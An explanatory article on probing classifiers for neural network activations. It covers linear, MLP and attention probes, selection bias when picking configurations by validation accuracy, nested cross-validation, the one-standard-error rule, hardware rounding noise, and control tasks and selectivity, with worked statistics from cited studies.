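# Selecting Probe Architectures by Validation Accuracy: How Much Hyperparameter Choice Matters for Probing Conclusions

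## What a probe is and which choices go into training one

A probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to find out what they encode. A network such as a large language model processes its input in a series of layers, and each layer represents every token (a word or a piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, its activations. A person can't tell from these numbers whether a sentence is true or whether its subject is plural, but a classifier trained on many labelled lists sometimes can. If it also predicts the label correctly for examples outside its training data, the activations carry some information about the property.

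*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review, traces probes to work on word embeddings in 2015 and to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio's work on image models in 2016. Researchers first used probes mostly to study what grammar a language model had learned. Companies now also use them to detect misuse. For example, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that screen requests to Google's Gemini models for attempted cyberattacks.

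### The experiment from start to finish

The researcher starts with a frozen model, whose weights stay fixed throughout, and inputs labelled for the property of interest, such as 2,000 statements marked true or false. The researcher runs each statement through the model once and stores the activation vector at one layer and one token position. If each vector has 4,096 numbers, the result is a table with 2,000 rows, 4,096 columns and a label for each row. The researcher then trains a separate classifier on some of the rows and measures how well it predicts the labels of the others.

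Training a probe involves choosing which layer and token positions to use. Kramár and colleagues use a single layer from the middle of the model. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) trains separate probes at all 12 layers of a frozen text encoder, after averaging the token vectors of each sentence into one vector of 768 numbers. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) compares averaging with taking the last token, taking a maximum over tokens, and taking a softmax-weighted sum.

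In Belinkov's formal set-up, a model *f* produces a representation *f*ₗ(*x*) of input *x* at layer *l*, and a probe *g* maps that representation to a predicted property *z*. The probe's score depends on both *f* and *g*, and on the data used to train each. Most of the difficulty in interpreting a probing result arises because it measures the model and the probe together.

### Linear, MLP and attention probes

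A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

*s* = **w** · **x** + *b*

A positive score *s* means "yes" and a negative one "no". Logistic regression, the usual version, also converts the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)). Each activation contributes to the score in proportion to its own value, regardless of the others, so the boundary between the two classes is flat.

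An MLP probe (from "multi-layer perceptron") with one hidden layer computes several weighted sums, sets the negative ones to zero, and then takes a weighted sum of what remains:

**h** = ReLU(**U** **x** + **c**),  *s* = **v** · **h** + *b*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Without it, the two layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and the probe would be linear. ReLU lets the probe detect properties that depend on a combination of features. For example, it can separate cases where exactly one of two features is present from cases where both or neither are, which no linear probe can do.

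An MLP probe can have far more parameters, or adjustable numbers, than a linear probe. For a yes-or-no label and 4,096 activations, the linear probe has 4,097 parameters, one weight per activation plus the constant. An MLP probe with *m* hidden units has *m* × 4,098 + 1, or 65,569 for 16 units and about 4.1 million for 1,000. With 2,000 labelled statements, even the linear probe has more parameters than examples, so the settings that restrain training matter for it too.

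An attention probe uses the activations of every token in a text to compute a weight for each token, then classifies the text from the weighted activations.

### The settings of a training run

Training starts from arbitrary weights and changes them step by step to reduce a loss, a number that grows when the probe gives high probability to wrong answers. A hyperparameter is a setting the researcher chooses before training begins.

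The learning rate sets the size of each step. A rate that is too small may leave the probe close to its starting point when training ends, while one that is too large makes the steps overshoot good weights. Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero, which discourages the probe from relying heavily on quirks of the training examples. Logistic regression software usually offers a closely related penalty, set by a constant *C*, where a smaller value means a stronger penalty. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026) tried seven values of *C*, from 0.0001 to 100.

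Early stopping ends training once the loss on held-out data stops improving. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) stopped training when that loss had stayed above its lowest value for more than three epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Tyagi and Heimersheim set this limit, called the patience, to 10 for their attention probes, with a learning rate of 0.0005 and no weight decay.

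The random seed determines the parts of training left to chance, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) trained five probes per model with different seeds and averaged the results. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 and kept the best, which makes the seed another setting to select.

Some of these settings don't matter for a linear probe. Logistic regression with a weight penalty has a single best solution, and a solver run to convergence will reach it regardless of seed or step size. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains* checked this by refitting its selected probes to a stricter tolerance, and all 120 validation scores moved by less than 0.1 points. An MLP probe can reach different solutions depending on the seed and step size.

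*Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021) gives the number of probes as representations × properties × probe types × configurations, where a configuration is one combination of settings. This number grows quickly. With 32 layers, one property, three probe types and 20 configurations, there are already 1,920 training runs, so researchers often search in stages. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) first tried logistic regression on averaged tokens at every fifth layer and kept the best five layers. It then compared other probe types and token rules, and finally tuned the penalty over six values. Searching in stages saves a lot of computing, but it leaves most combinations untried, and the best layers for logistic regression may not be the best for another probe type.

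### Data splits and scores

A careful experiment divides the labelled examples into three parts: a training set for fitting the probe's weights, a validation set for comparing configurations and picking one, and a test set for measuring the chosen probe once. The validation score can't replace the test score, because picking the probe that scored best on the validation set tends to make that score an overestimate. The study of multilingual questions used a 70/15/15 split.

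Small datasets limit how researchers can choose a probe's settings. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) set aside a fifth of the training data for validation when there were more than 128 examples. With 4 to 128 examples it used cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the validation set, and with three or fewer it chose settings by their training score. Tyagi and Heimersheim studied how well probes work with as few as one positive example. In their main experiments, they used no validation set and fixed every setting in advance.

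Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe labels correctly, and it is hard to interpret without a baseline. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) reports 93.5% for a probe that recognises names of people, places and the like, and 85.1% for one that recognises where a phrase starts. Always guessing the most common label scores 86.1% on names but only 59.3% on phrase starts, so the phrase-start probe beats guessing by a much larger margin despite its lower accuracy.

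AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ordering. It doesn't depend on the cut-off between "yes" and "no". Suppose two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.1. Three of the four positive–negative pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75, but a cut-off of 0.5 classifies only two of the four examples correctly. Choosing a probe by AUROC can therefore give a different result from choosing by accuracy.

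### Four conclusions that researchers draw

Belinkov notes that probing papers use words like "quality", "readability" and "extractability" without defining them precisely. Separating four claims is useful because the choice of probe matters differently for each.

The weakest claim is that the property can be predicted from the activations at all. Sometimes this is all a study needs to know. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of whether a speech model stores the speaker's identity, which matters for privacy. One success on unseen data is strong evidence for this claim, though researchers dispute how strong it is when the probe is flexible enough to learn the task by itself. A failure may only mean that the probe was the wrong one. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used activations from partway through DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to predict which of four answers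 the model would finally give. A linear probe reached 31.9% accuracy, hardly better than the 28.2% of a control trained on random labels, while an attention probe reached 88.0%. Anyone who had tried only the linear probe would have concluded that the answer was not there yet. The linear probe read one token at a time and ran with the attention probe's settings, so the gap probably has more to do with where the information is than with any need for a complicated formula.

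Only a linear probe can establish the stronger claim that the property can be read linearly, but a non-linear probe helps by showing how much the linear one misses. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) ran both kinds on networks trained on particle-detector data. The non-linear probe added more for one experiment than for another, where the paper took the small gain as a sign that the classes were already largely linearly separable.

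Many studies conclude that one layer or model encodes a property better than another. For such conclusions, the absolute score matters less than whether the ranking stays the same with a different probe. Ferreira and colleagues recommend checking the ranking across a range of probe sizes. They also warn against comparing vectors of different lengths, since shorter ones may reach their best accuracy with a smaller probe.

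Finally, the goal may simply be a good detector. Whoever deploys one wants few errors at low cost on real traffic, whether or not the probe is linear. Kramár and colleagues found that the best architecture had a weighted test error of 0.025, against 0.064 for an averaged linear probe, comparing runs with a typical seed. A linear probe can also outperform a more complex one. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained probes to detect malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. The linear probe scored between 0.948 and 0.972 AUROC across four layers, while the MLP probe on the same single layers never exceeded 0.947. However, both were trained at the same learning rate for ten epochs, so the MLP might have done better with its own settings.

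### Decodable is not the same as used

None of these four conclusions shows that the model *uses* the property. The probe is separate from the model and may use information that the model's later layers ignore. It may also detect something that merely correlates with the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes recovered a given grammatical property about as well from models trained on tasks that did not require it as from models trained on tasks that did.

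Testing whether a model uses a property requires changing its activations and observing the output. Elazar and colleagues did this with BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear classifier for a property, erased the direction it relied on from the activations, and repeated this until no linear classifier could beat guessing. The probe had recognised phrase starts very well, but erasing that information barely changed word prediction accuracy, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's own training, accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasure harmed word prediction, though six is a small sample.

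The erasure method also has weaknesses. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three grammatical properties. For two of them, erasing the same number of *random* directions hurt BERT even more than erasing the property did. With a gentler method, erasing detailed part-of-speech information cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 65%, while random erasure did almost nothing, so BERT does seem to use that property. They did not retest phrase boundaries, but their objection applies less to that result. Erasing phrase boundaries did no harm, so it is unlikely to have removed too much. It may have removed too little, because the method only erases what a linear classifier can find.

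A probe can also read information that does not affect the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied an image model trained to count shapes. In the final layers, linear probes read the count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those patches' activations with ones from another image did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but the same replacement changed the answer. Probe accuracy alone would therefore have misidentified which layers affect the answer, although the images were synthetic and very simple.

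All these experiments used linear probes, so even a simple probe can detect features that the network does not use. Some early probing work held that linear probes were safer because a complex one might infer such features. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found the same problem with a linear truth probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B. They split the activations into thousands of learned features and ranked these twice, by alignment with the probe and by effect on the model's true-or-false answer. Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists. Removing shared features flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only by alignment with the probe. The contrast shrank to 12% against 8.5% when they ranked features on one half of the data and tested on the other, so the direction of the result seems more reliable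 than its size.

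## How selection by validation accuracy works, and how much it flatters the winner

A probing study usually reports one probe, but its researchers have often trained dozens and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the configurations to try. Two architectures, three learning rates and five strengths of weight decay make 30.
2. Train one probe per configuration on the training set.
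3. Score every probe on the same validation set.
4. Keep the probe with the highest score.
5. Measure that probe once on the test set and report the result.

This search optimises the share of correct labels on data like the validation set. That is close to the real goal for someone who wants a detector and expects to use it on similar data. Other conclusions a study might draw depend on things validation accuracy doesn't measure. It doesn't account for simplicity, so on 200 examples an MLP probe with a million parameters beats a linear probe if it labels one more example correctly. It also doesn't show what the probe has learned. If most of the true statements in a data set are about geography, a probe that has learned to spot geography will do well on the validation set too. Nor does validation accuracy show whether the network uses the information.

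### Why the winning score is too high

A validation score is measured on a sample, so it has sampling error. If a probe's true accuracy is *p*, its score on *n* examples has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 200 examples and a true accuracy of 80%, this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points, so a score of 77% or 83% would not be unusual.

The validation score of a single probe fixed in advance is correct on average, but the highest of many scores tends to be too high. Suppose 30 configurations all have a true accuracy of 80%, and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The largest of 30 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner should score about 2.04 × 2.8 ≈ 5.8 points too high. This selection bias makes the winner look about 86% accurate, although it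 is no better than the other 29.

In practice the errors are not independent, because every probe faces the same validation examples and an oddly worded statement tends to fool most of them. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two probes. Each error then has a part that all the probes share and a part of its own. The shared part moves all 30 scores up or down together, so it can't help any probe win. Only the individual part contributes to the bias, and it is smaller than the full error by a factor of √(1 − ρ). For *k* equally good configurations,

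bias ≈ *m*ₖ × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) × √(1 − ρ)

where *m*ₖ is the expected maximum of *k* standard normal draws. A correlation of 0.9 shrinks the bias from 5.8 points to about 1.8. The table gives the bias in percentage points for a true accuracy of 80%.

| Configurations | *m*ₖ | 200 examples, independent errors | 200 examples, ρ = 0.9 | 1,000 examples, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
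| 10 | 1.54 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.1 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 9.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of configurations, and quadrupling the validation set halves it. Random seeds count as configurations here, so the row for 100 applies to keeping the best of 100 seeds, as Kramár and colleagues did. Comparing methods after unequal searches is unfair. In the table, with 200 examples and ρ = 0.9, a method that gets 100 tries has an advantage of about 1.7 points over an equally good one that gets two.

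The formula assumes that all configurations are equally good. If one is better than the rest by several standard errors, it wins because it is better, and its score is nearly unbiased. So the bias is largest when the choice of configuration makes the least difference to true accuracy.

### What a fresh test set repairs

The test examples weren't used to choose the winner, so its luck on the validation set doesn't carry over to them. In the example with 30 equal probes, the winner would score 80% on the test set on average. With 200 test examples, the score still has a standard error of 2.8 points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. This holds only if the researcher uses the test set once, because comparing several probes on it and reporting the best makes it a second validation set.

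Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, searched 1,920 configurations of an MLP probe for detecting mistakes in a language model's reasoning steps. The grid covered 32 layers, four hidden sizes, three learning rates and five strengths of weight decay, and they chose among the configurations using what they call "a small validation set". One of their three data sets contained only about 250 incorrect steps among more than 126,000, so the validation set can't have held many of them. On the test sets, the three selected probes scored between 0.54 and 0.56 AUROC, barely above chance. These scores show that the selected probes were poor, whatever their validation scores, but not whether one of the other 1,919 configurations would have done better.

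A fresh test set measures the chosen probe fairly, but the chosen probe may not be the better one. Suppose two configurations have true accuracies of 80% and 81%. With 200 validation examples, selection picks the worse one about 40% of the time if the two probes' errors are independent, and about 21% of the time if their errors are correlated at 0.9. For a detector, picking the worse one loses one point of accuracy. But if one probe is linear, the other is an MLP, and the study is meant to find which kind reads the property better, picking the worse one leads to the wrong conclusion.

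The loss can be much larger than one point. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, studied kernel ridge regression, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries and has settings that control their smoothness. They chose the settings 100 times, using the same 256 training points but a new set of 64 validation points each time. Some of the resulting boundaries were far too smooth and others far too jagged. With 256 validation points, the chosen settings clustered much more closely around the best ones.

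Cawley and Talbot also tuned the settings step by step on 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 examples each and averaged the results. The cross-validation error kept falling, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose. They call this over-fitting in model selection. The settings adapt to quirks of the examples used to compare them, just as a classifier's weights can adapt to quirks of its training examples.

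Having more settings to tune makes this worse. Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of their classifier on 13 standard data sets. The simple version had one width setting for all input features, and the flexible version had a separate width for each. The simple version is a special case of the flexible one, so with perfect tuning the flexible one would do at least as well. But on eight of the 13 data sets, the flexible version had a better selection score and a higher test error. The gap in test error was sometimes tiny, but on the "heart" data set the flexible version had an error of 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple one.

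Probe searches usually compare a fixed list of configurations, so they probably overfit the validation data less than the continuous tuning in these experiments does. The experiments still show that a classifier with a better selection score can be worse, even when nobody has used the test set.

### Nested cross-validation

A researcher with a few hundred labelled examples may not be able to spare a separate test set. Cross-validation lets each part of the data serve as the test set in turn. One shortcut is to choose the settings once using all the data and then cross-validate with those settings fixed, but every test fold has then already been used to choose them. Cawley and Talbot found that this shortcut lowered the estimated error on all 13 data sets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, even with only two settings to tune. In many cases the bias was about as large as the usual difference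 between competing classifiers. The textbook chapter *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* explains, for the related problem of choosing input features, that resampling can't measure the effect of a selection step that happens outside it.

Nested cross-validation avoids this by repeating the whole search inside every fold. With five folds and 30 configurations, it works like this:

1. Set aside one fifth of the data.
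2. On the remaining four fifths, run an ordinary five-fold cross-validation of all 30 configurations and pick the one with the best average score.
3. Retrain that configuration on the whole four fifths and score it on the fifth set aside.
4. Do the same for each of the other fifths and average the five scores.

This takes 5 × (30 × 5 + 1) = 755 training runs, which is practical for small probes on stored activations. The average estimates how well the whole procedure works, from searching the 30 configurations to keeping the best one. It doesn't describe a particular probe, since the five rounds may pick different configurations. If three rounds pick a linear probe and two pick an MLP, the results are not enough to tell which is better. To get a final probe, the researcher runs the search once more on all the data.

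Cawley and Talbot also showed that a biased evaluation can produce a false winner. They compared three classifiers on the 13 data sets, repeating the search for every split of the data, and found no significant difference. They then re-evaluated one of the three using a shortcut that was common at the time, which was to tune the classifier on the first five splits and reuse the median settings for all the others. It now beat the other two at the 95% significance level, though the classifier itself had not improved. In a further test, the shortcut helped most when the selection method was least reliable, so a comparison would still be unfair if every method used it.

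### A selection rule that prefers small probes

Step 4 doesn't have to pick the highest score. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a rule that also favours small probes, which affects what their results can show. They tested whether a reasoning model's activations indicate that an answer it has just reached is correct. They cut the model's reasoning into chunks at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, mark the answer in each chunk as right or wrong. The probes read the last layer's activations at the final token of each chunk. Six models and four collections of maths or logic problems gave 24 data sets, and they ran a separate search on each.

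They used 80% of each data set for training and 20% for validation, and kept separate problems for testing. The grid had three learning rates, three strengths of weight decay, eight class weights (which control how much the rarer label counts in training) and three hidden sizes: 0, 16 and 32. A hidden size of 0 means that there is no hidden layer, so the probe is linear. This makes 216 configurations, of which 72 are linear. Zhang and colleagues ranked the trained probes by validation accuracy, took the top ten, and kept the one with the smallest hidden size. Their appendix lists the hidden sizes they ended up with:

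| Model | GSM8K (maths) | MATH (maths) | AIME (maths) | KnowLogic (logic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 16 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| QwQ-32B | 0 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

The search returned a linear probe in 15 of the 24 cases, a probe with 16 hidden units in eight, and a probe with 32 in one. Zhang and colleagues take the many linear probes as a sign that correctness is "linearly encoded" in the activations.

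The count doesn't support that conclusion by itself, because the rule returns a linear probe whenever at least one of the top ten is linear, even if nine MLP probes scored higher. If hidden size made no difference and the ranking were random, the chance of finding no linear probe in the top ten would be (144/216) × (143/215) × … × (135/207), or about 1.6%. The rule would then return a linear probe 98% of the time, or on 23 or 24 of the 24 data sets. It actually returned one on 15. On the other nine, all of the top ten must have been MLP probes, and on the logic problems with R1-Distill-Llama-70B all ten must have had 32 hidden units. If anything, the table suggests that MLP probes had an edge on those nine data sets.

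That reading has weaknesses. Probes of the same size tend to make the same errors, so one size can fill the top ten by luck more easily than a random ranking would suggest. A rank also doesn't show the margin, and ten MLP probes might lead the best linear one by a fraction of a point. For the five models whose chunk counts appear in the appendix, the validation sets held roughly 840 to 1,800 chunks, which gives a standard error of 0.9 to 1.4 points at 80% accuracy. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because each problem supplied four to nine chunks on average and these resemble each other. Zhang and colleagues describe a random split of the chunks, so chunks from one problem could also land in both training and validation. A probe that had learned to recognise the problem would then score higher on the validation set, and larger probes may be better at this.

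Ranking by accuracy caused a different problem on GSM8K with QwQ-32B. On the test set, the chosen probe reached 83% accuracy and recognised 99% of the correct answers, but only because it labelled nearly every answer correct. Its macro F1, which weights both labels equally, was 0.49, compared with about 0.45 for always answering "correct". This probe is one of the 15 linear probes in the count, and it provides little evidence about how the model encodes correctness.

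The test scores of the other linear probes are better evidence. All four probes for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B were linear, and they reached 84% accuracy on GSM8K and 87% on MATH, where 76% and 80% of the training chunks had correct answers. So a linear probe can extract a good deal of information about correctness. Finding out whether an MLP probe extracts more would require comparing the best linear and best MLP probes from each search, but the appendix gives only the winners' settings.

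The practical result doesn't depend on this question. On MATH problems, Zhang and colleagues stopped R1-Distill-Llama-8B's reasoning once the probe, here a linear one, gave an answer a probability above 0.85. This cut token use by about 24% and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%.

### The one-standard-error rule

Statisticians have an older way of favouring simple models. The one-standard-error rule picks the simplest model whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022) traces it to work by Breiman and colleagues in 1984 on regression trees, where it made the chosen trees more stable. *Correlated Random Coefficient Distributions in Linear Panel Models* (2026) defines the acceptable candidates as every θ with

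CV(θ) ≤ CV(θ\*) + SE\*

where CV is the average cross-validation error, θ\* is the candidate with the lowest error, and SE\* is the standard error of that lowest error. It then takes the candidate with the most smoothing, and the smallest model if several are tied.

Suppose the best probe in a search is an MLP with 84% accuracy on 1,000 validation examples. Its standard error is 1.2 points, so every probe above 82.8% is acceptable, and a linear probe at 83% wins. This cut-off depends on how precise the scores are, whereas a top-ten cut-off depends on how many similar configurations are in the grid. Adding hidden sizes of 64 and 128 could fill the top ten with MLP probes and push out a linear probe that is only 0.2 points behind. In a small grid, the tenth-best probe might be five points worse than the best and still win because it is linear.

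Using one standard error as the threshold is a convention. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) compares it to the 5% level in significance testing, which also has no deeper justification, and notes that a one-sided test at that level would use about 1.6 standard errors. The choice can greatly affect model size. In one example in *Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* (2019), the one-standard-error rule selected models half the size of those with the lowest error.

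A more serious problem is that the original rule treats the scores as if they came from separate data. *Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026), a nuclear physics study, found that the rule chose models with far too few resonances (peaks in a reaction rate), while a version that accounted for the correlation between scores came close to the true number. *Identifying and Fitting Eclipse Maps of Exoplanets with Cross-Validation* (2024) uses the standard error of the *difference* between two models' scores and chooses the simpler model if the difference is smaller than that error.

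The same correction is easy to apply to probes. In the example above, the MLP probe scores 84% and the linear probe 83% on 1,000 examples. Suppose they disagree on only 26 of these, with the MLP right on 18 and the linear probe on eight. The standard error of the one-point difference is then about 0.5 points, so the linear probe is about two standard errors behind. Under the original rule, it would have counted as equally good.

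*Cross-validation* (2021) cites a proof that a single run of cross-validation can't give an unbiased estimate of its score's standard error, because the folds share training data. A single validation set doesn't have this problem for a fixed probe.

The rule also requires ranking candidates from simple to complex, which isn't always possible with probes. For example, an attention probe isn't clearly simpler or more complex than an MLP probe on averaged tokens. *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (2024) removes this requirement by adding one standard error to each candidate's estimated loss and choosing the candidate with the lowest total. This penalises uncertain estimates instead of complex models.

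Choosing a linear probe by the one-standard-error rule does not prove that a property is linearly encoded, because a smaller validation set gives a larger standard error and lets a linear probe qualify more easily. The rule shows only that the best linear probe's accuracy was within one standard error of that of the best probe of any kind. Whether this gap matters depends on the purpose. *Exhuming nonnegative garrote* similarly notes that the setting that predicts best is usually not the one that gives the simplest adequate description.

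### Noise from the hardware

So far we have treated the activations as fixed, but running the same model on the same text again can change them slightly. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. A graphics processor may change that order when the batch size, the number of texts it processes at once, is different. The number format also affects the rounding, because 16-bit formats round more coarsely than 32-bit ones.

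Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how much this affects probes. Khatri trained 768 linear and MLP probes on activations from three language models to recognise either positive film reviews or spam messages, then tested each probe on activations from the same texts with other batch sizes and number formats.

For probes reading the last token of the prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points, or five of the 1,066 test reviews, and in 74% of the comparisons it didn't change at all. For probes reading tokens that the model had generated, accuracy changed by up to 2.35 points. When only the batch size changed, probes trained on 32-bit activations kept exactly the same accuracy at every position.

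The larger changes at generated tokens come mostly from differences in the generated text. A rounding difference can make the model generate a different word, which changes the text that follows. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of the probes' predictions differed between two runs. The figure was 0.15% where the generated tokens matched at every position checked and 12.9% where they didn't. Much of this doesn't show up in accuracy, because new errors and new correct predictions largely cancel out.

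For selection, the effect at the prompt is small compared with sampling error, which is about one point for a test set of this size, but it can matter when candidates are nearly tied. On film reviews with Gemma-3-4B, the linear probe and the two kinds of MLP probe averaged 85.5%, 85.4% and 85.6% at the prompt, so a small shift could change which one comes first. Probes on generated text are more vulnerable to the effect. For instance, repeating Zhang and colleagues' experiment from scratch on other hardware could produce different reasoning and therefore a different data set. Their chunks also run to hundreds of tokens, whereas Khatri followed only 20.

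Khatri did not retrain or reselect probes under each condition, so the study doesn't show how often the winner of a search would change. Khatri also trained each probe with only one random seed, so it is hard to say whether 0.47 points is more or less than the ordinary variation from retraining.

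## What a more flexible probe adds, and what its accuracy then means

If an MLP probe beats a linear one by more than luck and selection bias can explain, the activations may hold the property in a form that a probe can extract with hidden units but not with a weighted sum alone. Or the probe may have learned the task itself from the training labels. With enough parameters, it can store which label goes with which word, and then it needs only the word's identity from the activations.

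A probe that has memorized such a list can still do well on validation examples it has never seen, because the same words appear in both sets. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) tried a dictionary lookup built from the training labels on part-of-speech tagging, the task of marking each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The lookup labelled 86% of English test words correctly without using any activations. Reading non-linear structure and learning the task therefore both raise validation accuracy, and selecting the probe with the highest score doesn't show how much each contributed.

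### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their control task gives every distinct word one random label, so if "dog" draws the label "verb", it counts as a verb in every sentence. They drew the labels with the frequencies of the 45 real tags, so both tasks had the same possible answers in similar proportions. The language model can't have learned anything about these labels, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. The best possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus any correct guesses on the rest. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

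Hewitt and Liang ran both tasks on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with nearly 40,000 training sentences. They compared linear probes with MLPs of one and two hidden layers. They also varied the hidden layer size, the weight decay, the number of training sentences and steps, and the dropout, which sets a random share of the inputs or hidden units to zero at each step. For the linear probe, they limited the rank of the weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions in the activations that the probe can use.

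| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, 0.4 dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One-layer MLP, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One-layer MLP, 0.4 dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One-layer MLP, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two-layer MLP, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
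| Two-layer MLP, 0.4 dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
| Two-layer MLP, 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

With default settings, the one-layer MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. Each score comes from about 40,000 words and has a standard error of about 0.08 points. A search by validation accuracy would therefore pick the MLP, which can memorise almost any labelling of the vocabulary, on a margin barely larger than the sampling error. Even the linear probe learned 71% of the control task's arbitrary labels.

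Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered real accuracy by 0.1 points and control accuracy by 12.2 points, so nearly all of those units were unnecessary for finding parts of speech. Some values of weight decay and smaller training sets also made MLPs more selective with little loss of accuracy on this task. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, made both MLPs slightly less selective. Researchers use dropout to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, but a memorised word list works on test sentences too, so a small gap does not rule out memorisation.

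The second task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In "the dog barked", for example, "dog" depends on "barked". In the control version, each distinct word always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Hewitt and Liang replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores a pair of words by a weighted sum of products of their activations. With default settings it reached 89.0% accuracy and a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's text gives 16.7, but its results table lists that figure for the version with dropout.) The one-layer MLP reached 92.3% accuracy with a selectivity of −0.7, and the two-layer MLP reached 93.9% with a selectivity of 1.9.

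Here the MLPs gained several points, and Hewitt and Liang infer that some information about sentence structure isn't available to a bilinear probe. That may be right, but the evidence is less clear than it looks from the default scores. With a little weight decay, the bilinear probe reached 91.0%, compared with 90.5% for the one-layer MLP they had tuned for selectivity. Only MLPs with control accuracies of about 90% or more beat the best bilinear probe.

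### When accuracy and selectivity disagree about layers

On part-of-speech tagging, the linear probe had higher accuracy on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 versus 31.4). The one-layer MLP showed the same pattern. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which is closer to ELMo's initial word vectors, and that probes use word identity to predict parts of speech.

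Control accuracy fell from 71.2% on the first layer to 65.2% on the second, which more than accounts for the gain in selectivity. Words are harder to identify in the second layer, but parts of speech aren't any easier to read there, so the gain doesn't show that the second layer is better. For grammatical dependencies, the bilinear probe was slightly less selective on the second layer (6.2 against 6.7) and five points less accurate.

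Selectivity is more clearly useful for comparing trained and untrained networks. Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained network that takes ELMo's word vectors as input. The one-layer MLP scored 97.1% on it and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone would suggest that training had added nothing. Selectivity was 1.6 for the untrained network and 8.8 for ELMo.

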